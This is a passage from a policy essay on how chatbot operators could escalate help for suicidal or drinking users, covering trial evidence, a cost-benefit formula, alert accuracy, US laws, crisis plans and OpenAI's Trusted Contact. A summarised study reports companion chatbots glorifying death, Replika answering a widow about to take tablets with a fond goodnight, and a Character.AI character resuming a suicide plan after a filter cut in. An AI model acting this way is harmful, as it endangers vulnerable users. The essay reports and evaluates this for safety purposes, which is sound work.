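Extra effort seems to help suicidal patients but not drinkers, though much of this difference comes from what the trials compared. SIPS and AESOPS compared one active intervention with a longer one. The suicide studies mostly compared an active intervention with usual care, and the alcohol trials that did the same, such as D'Onofrio's, also found a benefit. Nobody has shown that an hour of safety planning prevents more suicide attempts than twenty minutes. Both sets of results are consistent with a good first step working better than routine care, but the benefit of adding more of the same is unproven.

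For Neil's drinking, this supports starting with a plain answer and offering more if he wants it. McCambridge and Rollnick similarly suggested that the internet could deliver screening and simple feedback widely, leaving longer conversations to clinics. The trials don't justify an operator forcing a heavier step on him, since even voluntary heavier steps did not reduce drinking further.

If Neil says at 12:40 that he is thinking of suicide, the first step should still be one he can refuse, but it needs to offer much more than a helpline banner. The chatbot could help him write a safety plan. This takes more skill and time than showing a banner, but it leaves him just as much choice and gives him something to use after he closes the app. If he is in immediate danger, making a full plan could take too long.

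The largest gap in this evidence is that people delivered all of these interventions. A nurse who calls two days after a crisis can hear whether someone is drunk, change the plan with them and book an appointment. A scheduled message from an app may not have the same effect. Neither the veterans' study nor ED-SAFE tested the plan separately from the calls, so an operator that copies only the plan may be leaving out the part that worked. The operator could test this by giving some users a plan and others a plan with an offer of calls from a trained person, then comparing how many in each group later attempt suicide. Because attempts are rare, the trial would need tens of thousands of users who agreed to take part and to let researchers contact them afterwards. Few hospitals could recruit that many, but a company with a million such conversations a week might.

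## When to step up and when to skip a step

An operator who can take either a mild step or an intrusive one has to decide which to try first. Starting with the mild step may spare the person the intrusive one, but the person could die in the time it takes. A short formula compares this benefit with the risk. Nobody has measured its inputs for a chatbot, so the numbers below are illustrations, but they show which facts matter most.

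### Weighing a delay

Suppose Neil has written that he is going to kill himself tonight. The mild step is to help him ring his sister, and the intrusive step is to send an ambulance. Let *c1* be the burden of the mild step and *c2* that of the intrusive one, counting intrusion, distress and money in the same unit. The mild step succeeds with probability *s*. Trying it first adds a probability *d* of Neil's death, a harm of size *L*.

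- Sending the ambulance at once costs *c2*.
- Starting with the sister costs *c1*, plus (1 − *s*) × *c2* because a failed call still leads to an ambulance, plus *d* × *L* for the added danger.

Starting mild is better when *c1* + (1 − *s*) × *c2* + *d* × *L* is less than *c2*, which simplifies to:

*s* × *c2* > *c1* + *d* × *L*

The left side is the intrusion the operator can expect to avoid, and the right side is the price of trying to avoid it.

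Suppose *c1* = 1, *c2* = 20, *s* = 0.6 and *L* = 10,000, so that a death is 500 times as bad as an unwanted ambulance. The left side is 12, so *d* must be below 0.0011. The operator should therefore start mild only if doing so raises Neil's chance of dying by less than about 1 in 900.

That limit depends heavily on the input values. If a death is 5,000 times as bad as the ambulance, the limit drops to about 1 in 9,000. If the intrusive step is armed police at the door, with a harm of 100 instead of 20, the limit rises to about 1 in 170. Neil bears most of the harm of an unwanted visit, so the operator should not set *c2* based on its own convenience.

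The added danger *d* depends on how likely Neil is to be in real danger and, if he is, how likely a delay is to kill him. Here are some invented values for a mild step that takes half an hour.

| Time | Chance that he is in real danger tonight | Chance that the delay would then be fatal | *d* | Start mild? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11:40 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.00001 | Yes |
| 12:40 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 100 | 0.0002 | Yes |
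| 1:15 | 1 in 3 | 1 in 20 | 0.017 | No |

At 1:15, the danger of a half-hour delay is about fifteen times the limit. But if ringing his sister takes two minutes, and the danger is spread evenly over the half hour, *d* falls to about 0.0011, which is at the limit. So in an emergency, the slow steps are the ones to skip, and these are not always the mild ones. Delay is far less dangerous with drinking, so the AESOPS trial could wait four weeks before offering a heavier step.

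An operator can also run two steps at once. If a reviewer opens the case while the chatbot is still talking to Neil, the review delays nothing. But a stranger then reads his messages even if the call to his sister would have been enough.

### When a failed step loses the person

The formula assumes that the ambulance would work as well at 1:45 as at 1:15. It may not, because Neil might be annoyed by the chatbot's questions and close the app, or refuse to say where he is.

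Let *q* be the chance that a failed mild step ends contact with him, and *r* the chance that he then dies when the intrusive step would have saved him. The right side of the formula gains the term (1 − *s*) × *q* × *r* × *L*. This ignores the small saving from not sending an ambulance after contact is lost. With *q* = 0.1 and *r* = 0.01, the new term is 4 and the limit on *d* falls from 0.0011 to 0.0007. With *r* = 0.05, the term is 20, and starting with the mild step is the wrong choice even if it takes no time.

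These are also illustrations, but they show how important it is to keep Neil in the conversation. A lecture and a gentle question are both mild steps, but the lecture is more likely to drive him away. Losing contact is most dangerous when nobody else knows that the person is at risk. Sophie Rottenberg had told ChatGPT that she wanted to die, while her parents, NPR reported, had attributed her anxiety to job hunting.

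Intrusive steps also drive people away, though often not until the next crisis. Someone who confided in a chatbot and got a police visit may tell nobody next time, and other users may hear about it and keep quiet. This loss of trust belongs in *c2*, because an operator that counts it only against the mild steps will escalate too readily.

A mild step can also seem to have worked when it hasn't. Neil may write that he feels better just to make the questions stop. The operator should look for something harder to fake, such as a message from his sister saying that she is with him.

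### Why most alerts are wrong

The formula needs an estimate of how likely a user is to be in danger, and the operator's first estimate usually comes from a classifier. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of a million users is at real risk, and the classifier has 90% sensitivity (the share of people at risk whom it flags) and 99% specificity (the share of everyone else whom it doesn't flag). It would flag 900 people correctly and 9,990 incorrectly, so only about 8% of its alerts would be right.

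If the operator sent an ambulance after every alert, at a cost of 20 units each, the total would be 217,800 units. Since a death counts as 10,000 units, the ambulances would have to save about 22 lives to be worth it. If every alert were right, saving two lives would be enough.

Catching more of the real cases hardly increases the share of alerts that are right. At 100% sensitivity, that share would be about 9%. Raising specificity to 99.9% would bring it to 47%, because nearly all the errors come from the many people who are not at risk.

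The operator can check each alert before doing anything intrusive, instead of waiting for a better classifier. Suppose the chatbot asks everyone it flags whether they are thinking of killing themselves tonight, and 80% of those at risk say yes, as do 5% of the others. A reviewer then reads the remaining cases and upholds 90% of the real ones and 20% of the false ones. These rates are invented.

| Stage | At real risk | Not at risk | Share at real risk |
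| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All users | 1,000 | 999,000 | 0.1% |
| Flagged by the classifier | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| Also answered yes | 720 | 500 | 59% |
| Also upheld by a reviewer | 648 | 100 | 87% |

The question accounts for most of the benefit and takes the user very little effort. It also brings in new information, whereas a reviewer reads many of the same words as the classifier and may be misled by the same song lyric or dark joke. The table's figures are calculated as if their mistakes were independent, so they probably overstate how much the reviewer helps. A reviewer is still useful for seeing context, such as that the user is writing a novel.

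Asking first also saves staff time. At five minutes a case, reviewing every alert would take about 908 hours, and reviewing only those where the person answered yes would take about 102. That difference matters to a team as small as the one the Pulitzer Center described at OpenAI.

The checks miss some people at risk. By the last row of the table, 352 of the 1,000 people at risk are no longer included. The operator should therefore use the checks to decide who gets an intrusive step, and keep offering help to everyone the classifier flagged. Someone who answers no should still see a helpline number.

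Users' answers also depend on what they expect to happen next. If they learn that answering yes leads to a visit from the police, fewer of them will say yes. If the share of honest answers fell from 80% to 50%, the question would miss half the people it was meant to find. An operator that wants truthful answers has to tell users what it does with their answers, and users will find it easier to be truthful if the response to a yes is mild.

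Missed cases are a practical problem. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report that OpenAI's alerts to the parents of suicidal teenagers did not go out. If an operator publishes only the number of alerts it sends, readers can't tell how many it should have sent.

### What trained counsellors could foresee

Telephone counsellors can hear a caller's voice and ask any question. The Beijing Psychological Support Hotline followed up with the callers its counsellors considered most at risk. In *Risk factors for subsequent suicidal acts among 12–25-year-old high-risk callers*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied young people who called in 2017 and 2018. The hotline rated callers as high-risk if they planned to attempt suicide within 72 hours, had attempted it in the past two weeks, or were in the middle of an attempt.

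The hotline reached 1,656 of 2,000 such callers for at least one follow-up. Within a year, 278 of them (16.8%) had attempted suicide, seven fatally.

The counsellors may still have been right about the other 83%. They gave high-risk callers up to 90 minutes of structured help and scheduled six follow-up calls, which may have prevented some attempts. The true share who acted is also probably higher than 16.8%, because the hotline lost touch with many people. The 344 it never reached were more likely to have reported strong suicidal intent, and those it did reach were followed for less than five months on average. Since the study left out low-risk callers, it cannot show how many attempts the rating missed.

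Even among high-risk callers, it was hard to tell who would act.

| What counsellors recorded | Callers who later acted | Callers not known to have acted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planned to act within 72 hours | 39.9% | 43.2% |
| Very little hope at the start of the call | 57.2% | 48.8% |
| Two or more earlier attempts | 52.9% | 46.8% |
| Alcohol or drug misuse | 14.7% | 10.6% |
| Suicidal intent eased during the call | 43.9% | 53.6% |

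Everyone in the study who had no stated plan had recently attempted suicide or was attempting it during the call, so the first row compares two very dangerous situations. It does not mean that an operator can ignore a stated plan.

Low hope was one of the stronger predictors. Wu and colleagues found that, after adjusting for other factors, callers with very little hope acted at about twice the rate of the others. But a factor that doubles someone's risk can still be nearly useless for picking out individuals. An alarm based on low hope alone would have caught 57% of the callers who later acted, and it would also have gone off for 49% of those not known to have acted.

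The last row is more useful to a chatbot, which can ask about intent again before the conversation ends. Callers whose intent eased during the call later acted at a little over half the rate of those whose intent did not. The counselling may explain the difference, or the callers who improved may have been in less danger to begin with. Either way, a chatbot has reason to step up if the user's intent hasn't eased after an hour of talking, and to hold off if it has.

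About 60% of first attempts came within a month of the call, as did six of the seven deaths. If those six deaths among 1,656 people were spread evenly over 30 days, the daily risk was about 1 in 8,000, well below the 1 in 900 limit in the earlier example. If three of them happened on the first day, that day's risk was about 1 in 550, well above the limit. These estimates are crude because they rest on very few deaths, all among people who had already had counselling. But they show that an operator who knows someone is at high risk this month still can't tell from that alone whether the risk is low enough to wait until morning.

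### How chatbots reply at two stages of a crisis

A ladder also requires the chatbot to respond differently as the danger grows. Liao, Lim and colleagues, at Singapore's media and technology regulator and the safety organisation FAR.AI, tested this in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (October 2026). They tested both general-purpose models and companion apps, which people use for friendship or romance.

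Liao and colleagues ran 960 conversations of 20 turns each between eight chatbots and an AI model playing six invented people, from a 13-year-old girl to a 68-year-old widow. In half of the conversations, the person was thinking about suicide without a plan (ideation), and in the other half they had a method, the means or a time (planning). Each chatbot had ten conversations with each person at each stage. The chatbots were Replika, three Character.AI characters, Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Another model, GPT-5.4, marked each reply for harmful behaviour, such as glorifying death or discouraging professional help, and for protective behaviour.

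At the ideation stage, the companion apps referred the user to crisis help in 5.4% of conversations, compared with 82.9% for the general models. At the planning stage, the companion apps still did so in only 17.9% of conversations, compared with 96.7% for the general models.

The table gives the average number of harmful behaviours per conversation for some of the chatbots.

| Chatbot | Ideation | Planning |
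| --- | --- | --- |
| Character.AI "Best Friend" | 10.6 | 21.2 |
| Character.AI "Therapist" | 12.2 | 17.9 |
| Replika | 6.0 | 18.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 8.9 | 15.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.0 | 1.3 |

Most of these chatbots gave worse responses when they should have stepped up their intervention. In one conversation, the widow said she was about to take her tablets, and Replika replied with what amounted to a fond goodnight. In another, Character.AI's content filter interrupted a long discussion of a suicide plan at turn 18, but the character resumed it at turn 19. Stepping up to an interruption doesn't help the user if the operator then lets the conversation resume unchanged.

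By contrast, GPT-5.5 and Gemini had fewer conversations with repeated harmful behaviour at planning than at ideation. Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest rate of such conversations overall, at 10%. As a group, the general models did more than repeat a helpline number. They assessed the danger and directed the user to help nearly six times per conversation, up from about two, and encouraged the user to contact other people 5.5 times, up from 3.6.

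Recognising the risk did not ensure a safe response. Grok fully recognised the risk in 85% of its conversations, yet 82.5% of them contained at least five instances of harmful behaviour. This fits the ED-SAFE finding that screening alone made little difference in hospitals.

Each conversation in the study belonged to a single stage, so the comparison between stages does not follow one person from despair to a plan. Liao and colleagues caution that the AI judge may react to more explicit language, and that the simulated user may behave differently at the planning stage. Their scoring was also stricter at that stage, because a chatbot that missed a single statement of a plan could not be scored as fully recognising the risk. That may explain part of the fall in Claude's full recognition, from 100% to 76.7%. Six experts checked the definitions of the behaviours but not the judge's scores, and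 the judge came from the same company as GPT-5.5. The gap between 5% and 83% for referrals is too large for these problems to explain, but they make smaller differences between the general models less reliable.

### Signs spread over many messages

A classifier that checks one message at a time will miss some users whose danger builds slowly, because a message can seem harmless without the context of earlier ones. OpenAI gives this as a reason for looking at patterns within a long conversation and across several conversations.

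Such a history can make alerts much more accurate. In the illustration above, 1 user in 1,000 was at risk, and 8% of the classifier's alerts were correct. If 1 in 20 were at risk among people who talked about suicide earlier in the week, about 83% of its alerts about them would be correct, with the same sensitivity and specificity.

In its own tests on long single conversations, OpenAI measured improvements in safe responses of 50% on suicide and self-harm and 16% on harm to others. Across several conversations, the improvement on harm to others was 52%. OpenAI wrote these conversations to resemble high-risk situations, so the figures may not carry over to ordinary use. Without the starting rates, a 50% improvement could mean that safe responses rose from 40% to 60%, leaving 40% unsafe, or from 60% to 90%.

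Using a person's history also has drawbacks. The operator has to keep notes on the person's worst moments, and a note about one bad night could make an innocent question look sinister weeks later. The operator can limit this by giving a warning sign less weight as it ages. Judging by the Beijing hotline, a sign should carry the most weight in its first month.

### When the law requires a referral

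California and New York are among the American states that have set triggers by statute. California's SB 243, passed in 2025, covers companion chatbots regardless of the user's age. Operators must have a protocol that refers a user to a crisis service, such as a suicide hotline or text line, if the user "expresses suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm". According to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026), they must also publish the protocol and, from July 2027, report each year how many referrals they issued.

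New York's law is similar but explicitly requires detection. *Prohibitions and requirements* (New York State Senate, 2025) bars anyone from offering an AI companion without a protocol for making reasonable efforts to detect suicidal ideation or expressions of self-harm. An operator that detects either must refer the user to a crisis service.

In September 2026, a California law named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025, added a second trigger that applies only to children. *SB 1119* (GovBuddy, 2026) keeps the SB 243 trigger for everyone.

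| Law | Whom it covers | Trigger | What the operator must do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 243 | All users | The user expresses suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm | Refer the user to a crisis service |
| New York, Article 47 | All users | The operator detects suicidal ideation or self-harm | Refer the user to a crisis service |
| California, SB 1119, from 1 July 2027 | Under-18s | The operator determines that there is a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm | Notify a linked parent, or give the child direct access to a crisis line |

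The first two triggers have low thresholds, which suits a referral because a false alarm only shows someone a phone number they don't need. Neither law requires the operator to wait for a plan or judge how soon someone might act. Neil clearly meets both triggers at 1:15. It is less clear whether he does at 12:40, when he writes that nothing will get better and he is tired of pretending. Asking him directly would settle this more reliably than legal interpretation could.

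The third trigger is higher because telling a parent is more intrusive. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reported that operators will have to alert parents, but under the statute they can alert either a parent or a crisis line. An operator that notifies a parent must tell the child, and the law does not require a notice that would risk serious harm to the child. A firmer duty to tell a parent applies once the operator knows that a child has died or seriously harmed themselves because of the conversations. The law does not define "credible and imminent", so each operator will have to set its own threshold.

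California's yearly count will show how often operators make referrals, but not how many referrals were unnecessary, how many people at risk never got one, or whether anyone called the hotline. An operator could improve its count by showing the hotline number more often.

A newer law, New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), may make it harder to step up for young people. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires operators to check a user's age before treating them as an adult. The features it bans for minors include unprompted questions about a user's emotions that go beyond a direct response, and the use of health information from an earlier session or from more than twelve hours before. Read literally, the law would stop a chatbot from connecting a 16-year-old's message about suicide on Tuesday with a question about medicines on Friday. California also turns off long-term memory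 for children by default, but exempts information needed to keep the child safe.

New York's new law left the state's older duty to detect suicidal users in place, and it is not yet settled how the two laws fit together. In LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, the policy analyst Justine Gluck called the new prohibitions broadly worded and said it was unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends. If a teenager has just written about wanting to die, asking whether they mean to kill themselves is probably allowed, since the question responds directly to what they wrote. Asking the next morning how they are feeling may not be, although the Beijing hotline made its first follow-up call one day later.

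## Consent given in advance

When someone consents in advance, he decides while thinking clearly what other people may do if he later isn't. At 1:15 Neil has drunk too much to say reliably whether he would want his sister to know, so an operator has to guess. It could have asked him on Sunday afternoon, when he was sober. If he had agreed to an alert then, sending it would still expose something private, but it wouldn't override him.

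Psychiatric patients have made such arrangements for decades. Some carry crisis cards, which *Preventing compulsory admission to psychiatric inpatient care* traces to the voluntary sector. A card can list people the patient trusts and treatments that have helped or harmed before. A joint crisis plan contains similar information, but the patient negotiates it with the clinicians who will have to act on it. The strongest form is the self-binding directive, in which the patient consents in advance to treatment they expect to refuse during a crisis.

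### Tied to the mast

A self-binding directive is also called a Ulysses contract, after the hero of the *Odyssey*. Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song lured sailors to their deaths, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and keep him there even if he begged for release.

Gergel and Owen (2015), in *Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder*, make the case for such contracts through P, a 48-year-old former electrician who has had about twenty psychiatric admissions. During one manic episode he lost everything in his flat, including the bed. His family can usually spot an episode early, but at that stage P refuses treatment and seems to be in control, so doctors wait until he is much worse. When he is well, P says that although he hates compulsory treatment, he wants it as soon as he shows the signs he has listed, such as fast speech, irritability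 and "bible-bashing".

P knows from experience how mania harms him, and he makes his request while he has capacity. When he is manic he may still reason fluently, but he can't apply what he knows to himself. In one study that Gergel and Owen cite, 97% of people who entered a psychiatric ward with mania had impaired capacity to decide about treatment. Gergel and Owen appeal to what the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin called precedent autonomy, the idea that the choices a person makes while autonomous take priority over what he wants when he isn't.

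But nurses would hold P down while he is manic, and he objects to it then. He remembers his life and thinks the doctors have misdiagnosed him. A contract that nobody could revoke would also bind people who change their minds for good reasons.

According to *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder*, advocates usually intend the contract to be binding even though the patient will probably still be legally competent when it takes effect. Dutch law comes close to allowing this. Gergel and Owen describe a Dutch directive that authorised six weeks of detention and treatment for a woman with bipolar disorder if she showed at least two of eight signs. The signs included buying presents and inviting people to dinner, so ordinary sociable behaviour could meet the threshold.

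Gergel and Owen would add a safeguard. If P showed his warning signs, his doctors would have to offer treatment and, if he refused, assess his capacity at once. They could detain him only if he lacked capacity; otherwise he could revoke the directive. This protects a genuine change of mind, but it weakens what P asked for, because his complaint is that he passes for competent just when treatment would help most. Gergel and Owen answer that assessors should compare him with his own description of himself when ill, and rely less on how coherent he sounds that day. That would probably bring treatment forward. But if assessors took the warning signs themselves as proof of incapacity, they would in effect be applying the Dutch rule.

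Another argument for siding with the well P is that his ordinary values last for years, while mania interrupts them and passes. This argument fits Neil less well. If he has felt hopeless since the spring, an operator can't declare that the cheerful Neil is the real one. A better argument in his case is that the vodka will wear off by the afternoon, and he can then decide again if he is still alive. A message to his sister is also a far smaller imposition than six weeks on a ward, so it needs less justification.

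Many of the people such contracts would bind seem to support them. In *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021) surveyed 565 people with the condition. 82% supported the directives, mostly because their thinking becomes distorted when they are ill, and 12% rejected them. Of those who rejected them, 40% said that their thinking when unwell was still valid. The 82% is probably too high for people with bipolar disorder in general, because fewer than 6% of the charity mailing list that received the survey completed it, and the question began with a statement that some people thought the idea was good.

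### Whether crisis plans reduce force

Researchers have mostly tested milder, unenforceable arrangements, and have counted the patients whom doctors later detained or treated under mental health law.

*Effect of joint crisis plans on use of compulsory treatment in psychiatry* (Henderson, Flood and colleagues, 2004) reports an experiment with 160 people in southern England who had psychosis or bipolar disorder and a recent hospital stay. Half were to make a joint crisis plan. A project worker from outside the clinical team ran the meetings, the patient could bring a friend, and the patient alone chose the final wording. The other half received leaflets. *Clinical outcomes of Joint Crisis Plans to reduce compulsory treatment* (Thornicroft, Farrelly and colleagues, 2013) reports the CRIMSON trial, which repeated the experiment with 569 people from 64 clinical teams.

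| | Henderson and colleagues | CRIMSON |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Follow-up | 15 months | 18 months |
| Compulsory admission or treatment, with a plan | 13% | 18% |
| Compulsory admission or treatment, without a plan | 27% | 20% |
| Effect (95% confidence interval) | Risk ratio 0.48 (0.24 to 0.95) | Odds ratio 0.90 (0.58 to 1.39) |

If the earlier result is right, the plans spared about one patient in seven from compulsion. The result is less certain than it looks because compulsion was a secondary outcome, and the trial found no clear difference in its primary outcomes, admissions of any kind and time in hospital. Only 36% of eligible patients took part, and some who declined said that nobody would take any notice of the plan.

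*Crisis-planning interventions for people with psychotic illness or bipolar disorder* (Molyneaux, Turner and colleagues, 2019) reports that staff in the CRIMSON trial drew up almost half of the plans during routine review meetings because they had not made time for a separate one. Many patients could not remember the planning as a distinct event, and some said that staff did not follow the plan in later crises. *Advance decision-making in mental health* attributes the conflicting results of CRIMSON and the first trial mainly to clinicians' commitment. The facilitator in the first trial was a senior nurse whom most of the teams knew, while the CRIMSON facilitators were strangers to them.

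That explanation is plausible, but people thought of it after seeing the results. The smaller trial may also have overstated the effect by chance. CRIMSON's confidence interval excludes the halving that Henderson and colleagues found, but includes a reduction of about a third.

Molyneaux and colleagues pooled five trials and found that people with crisis plans had a 25% lower risk of compulsory admission (confidence interval 7% to 39%). Without one trial that lost many more people from the crisis-plan group than from the comparison group, the reduction was 22% and the interval just included no effect. An earlier meta-analysis, summarised by NEJM Journal Watch, covered 13 trials of four approaches, including compulsory outpatient treatment and payments for taking medicine. Advance statements were the only approach that clearly reduced compulsory admissions, by 23% according to *Advance directives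 in patients with schizophrenia*. The two reviews share four trials of crisis plans, so their agreement adds little evidence.

In a newer French trial, *Effect of Psychiatric Advance Directives Facilitated by Peer Workers on Compulsory Admission* (2022), peer workers helped patients write their directives. The Hospitalist reported a 42% reduction in compulsory admissions over a year, though the risk fell by less if that figure refers to odds.

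Crisis plans do not seem to keep people out of hospital. In Molyneaux and colleagues' analysis, voluntary admissions were 17% more common among people with plans, although this could be due to chance. Some patients may have agreed to admission because they trusted staff to respect their wishes in hospital. That would still be a gain on an escalation ladder, because admission is much less intrusive when the patient has agreed to it.

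None of these trials tested a message to a friend, and they measured compulsion, not suicide. The useful lesson for an operator is that the people who must act on a plan should know about it and take it seriously. *Effect of Crisis Plans on Admissions and Emergency Visits* (Ruchlewska, Wierdsma and colleagues, 2014) compared plans that patients made with their clinician, plans they made with a patient advocate, and usual care. In these groups, 10%, 16% and 26% of patients respectively later had a court-ordered admission. The difference between the two kinds of plan is small enough to be due to chance, but it favors plans made with the clinician, which fits that lesson.

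Clinics may also have trouble finding a plan in an emergency. *Integration of Psychiatric Advance Directives Into the Patient-Accessible Electronic Health Record* proposes digital directives for this reason. A user's instructions to a chatbot are already easy to find, because they are in the same account as the conversation in which he needs them. But getting people to write instructions is as hard for a chatbot company as for a clinic.

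### Trusted Contact, step by step

OpenAI launched its version, Trusted Contact, in May 2026. Neil opens ChatGPT's settings and enters his sister's email address and, if he wants, her phone number. According to OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, he can have only one contact, who must be an adult. His sister receives an invitation that explains the role, and she has a week to accept. The feature is inactive until she does. If she declines or lets the invitation lapse, OpenAI tells Neil so that he can ask someone else.

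At 1:15 OpenAI's automated systems pick up his message. ChatGPT tells him that it may notify his sister, encourages him to contact her himself, and suggests some opening words. A small team of trained people then reviews the situation, aiming to finish within an hour. If they see a serious safety concern, his sister gets a short notice by email, text, WhatsApp or the app. The notice says that he discussed suicide in a way that may be a serious concern and asks her to check in, but it doesn't quote anything he wrote.

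| Step | How it protects autonomy | How it can fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nomination | Neil decides whether to take part and who will hear | He may have nobody to name, or use a work or university account, where the feature is unavailable |
| Acceptance | His sister can refuse the role | If he sets it up in the middle of a crisis, she may not accept in time |
| Detection | Talk of suicide can trigger it, but heavy drinking alone does not | The software can miss a hint or flag a dark joke |
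| Notice to Neil | He hears first and can tell her in his own words | He may panic, deny everything or close the app |
| Human review | A person checks the case before his sister hears of it | Strangers read the exchange, and an hour may be too long |
| Alert | His conversation stays private | She may be asleep, or not realise how urgent it is |

The notice to Neil is the best part of the design. OpenAI commits not to send the conversation to human reviewers or alert his contact unless he has received a notice, so he doesn't have to wonder, each time he mentions a bad day, whether his sister has heard about it. The notice may also achieve more than the alert, because the most useful outcome is for him to ring her before the reviewers have finished.

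The alert protects Neil's privacy but leaves him somewhat less safe. His sister could not tell from OpenAI's sample wording whether he had written that he was wondering about suicide or that he would die that night and had the means in his flat. She might therefore wait until after breakfast to ring him. An operator could let Neil settle this on Sunday by asking him whether an alert may say that the danger seems immediate. Patients in Henderson and colleagues' trial had similar control over what their plans revealed.

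Neil is also agreeing to whatever his sister does next. OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* advises her to ask him plainly about suicide and, if he isn't ready to talk but seems safe, to respect that. If she can't reach him, it suggests trying another trusted person, and tells her to call emergency services if she thinks he is in immediate danger. So a message he consented to could bring a neighbour or an ambulance crew to his door, which he did not clearly consent to. OpenAI recommends that users talk to their contact beforehand. That conversation would let Neil tell her whom to ring first and what he would rather avoid, which is much of what a joint crisis plan does.

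### Can he untie himself?

Trusted Contact is less binding than a Ulysses contract because users can remove their contact in settings at any time, without anyone first assessing their capacity. Neil, drunk and frightened at 1:15, could presumably remove his sister as his contact right after reading that she might be alerted. OpenAI does not explain in its help pages whether that would stop an alert already under review.

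There are good reasons to let Neil cancel the arrangement. He may have fallen out with the woman he named since Sunday, or have named her only because she pressed him to. *Ethical Issues in Clinical Decision-Making about Involuntary Psychiatric Treatment* reports wide agreement that a patient with capacity can always withdraw prior consent, and a chatbot is badly placed to judge that Neil lacks capacity. But if he can cancel in a few taps at the worst moment of the night, the arrangement may fail him in the situation he set it up for.

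An operator could ask him on Sunday whether a removal should take effect at once or after twenty-four hours. Users who want to bind themselves could choose the delay, and everyone else could keep immediate removal. Gergel and Owen would allow enforcement only after a finding of incapacity, which a delayed removal would skip, but they were writing about detention. For a short message that reveals no conversation and goes to someone the user chose, a day's delay that he requested himself seems defensible.

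His sister can also remove herself as his trusted contact. According to OpenAI's *Declining or removing yourself as a trusted contact*, this can take up to a week after she contacts support.

### When the contact is a parent

Trusted Contact grew out of alerts that OpenAI already sent to parents and guardians who had linked their accounts with a teenager's. Those alerts cover signs of acute distress, a broader trigger than talk of suicide. Teenagers have less say over who is alerted because Trusted Contact is only for adults, so a 16-year-old can't use it to name an aunt or a teacher instead.

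Parents are legally responsible for their children, and a younger teenager may not be able to weigh a decision about her own safety, so her consent reasonably counts for less than Neil's. This argument is weaker for someone a month short of eighteen. It fails if the teenager is afraid of her parent, because the alert would reveal her secret to that parent. California's SB 1119 makes an exception for such cases.

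An operator can consider a teenager's wishes without letting her block an alert. It can warn her before it alerts anyone, let her speak to her parent first, keep her messages out of the alert, and ask whether she would prefer it to contact a different adult. The operator also has to make sure the alerts work. Parents who have switched them on may assume that no alert means nothing is wrong, so the reported failure of OpenAI's alerts could have left some of them less watchful than they would have been without the feature.

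### Consent from people who have never heard of it

In September 2026, four months after the launch, NPR's Rhitu Chatterjee checked how ChatGPT tells people about Trusted Contact. Chatterjee used ChatGPT but had never been told about the feature, and neither had her editor or several other users she asked. Her colleague Megan Lim then opened a new account, and the app did not mention the feature during setup. When Lim asked about it, the chatbot replied that she might be thinking of another app. It acknowledged the feature only after Chatterjee corrected it.

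Lim seems to have been speaking to the chatbot aloud, and OpenAI told NPR that Trusted Contact did not yet work in voice mode, which may explain part of the confusion. A person who talks to ChatGPT because he is too upset to type would not have had the feature at all. The sample is also tiny, a handful of journalists and their acquaintances, but someone looking for help should not have to argue with the software about whether the help exists.

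OpenAI's spokesperson, Gaby Raila, told NPR that the company had seen "good adoption" but gave no numbers. The adoption rate matters more than anything else about the design, because improving the later steps can't help a user who never named a contact. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that 5% of the people at risk have an active contact, the software catches 80% of their crises, reviewers uphold 90% of those, and half of the contacts respond in time. The feature then reaches 1.8% of the people at risk. Perfect detection would raise that only to about 2.3%, whereas getting 30% of people to name a contact would raise it to nearly 11%.

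Raila said that when ChatGPT detects suicidal thoughts in a typed conversation, it "may" suggest setting up a contact. This is better than nothing, but it comes late, because a contact who is asleep can't accept the invitation that night and a person in crisis is no longer deciding calmly, which is what gives advance consent its authority. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that ideally all users would be offered the feature before any emergency. OpenAI could do this with one optional question at sign-up, much as a doctor's office asks for an emergency contact.

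The psychologist Ursula Whiteside, who runs the charity Now Matters Now, found OpenAI's feature simple to set up, though she thought it might be harder for someone who was very upset. She and her colleagues had held focus groups with people who had survived suicide attempts or were struggling with suicidal thoughts, and participants had asked for something similar that they could arrange while thinking clearly. Arthur Evans, head of the American Psychological Association, said in OpenAI's announcement that the feature helps people choose someone in advance while keeping their autonomy. His association had worked with OpenAI on the feature, so his praise should count for less than Whiteside's.

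Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, doubted that the feature would reach people who have never told anyone. People who are seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden and others would be better off without them, and she was not sure a chatbot could get them past that. She also thought a chatbot could not help someone work out whom to name the way a trained clinician does. Even so, she thought the feature gave people another chance of human support.

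Whiteside's groups already knew that talking to somebody helps. Sophie Rottenberg, who confided only in ChatGPT, was in the position Lockman describes. For someone like her, a form in the settings menu probably isn't enough. The chatbot would have to ask what makes telling people hard, perhaps over several conversations, before asking for the name of someone to contact.

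## How crisis lines send help without consent

Most people in crisis have not named an emergency contact or written a crisis plan, so whoever is talking to them has to decide what to do during the conversation. Counsellors at 988, the American suicide and crisis line, make these decisions every day, and their rules allow them to send an ambulance or the police to someone who has refused both. The line publishes those rules and some figures on how often counsellors use them, so a chatbot operator can study an escalation ladder that is already in use.

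988 is a network of more than 200 independent centres that answer calls, texts and online chats. The nonprofit Vibrant Emotional Health has run it for SAMHSA, a federal health agency. 988 replaced the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline in July 2022 and has since received 23.3 million contacts, according to KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026).

### The ladder in the policy

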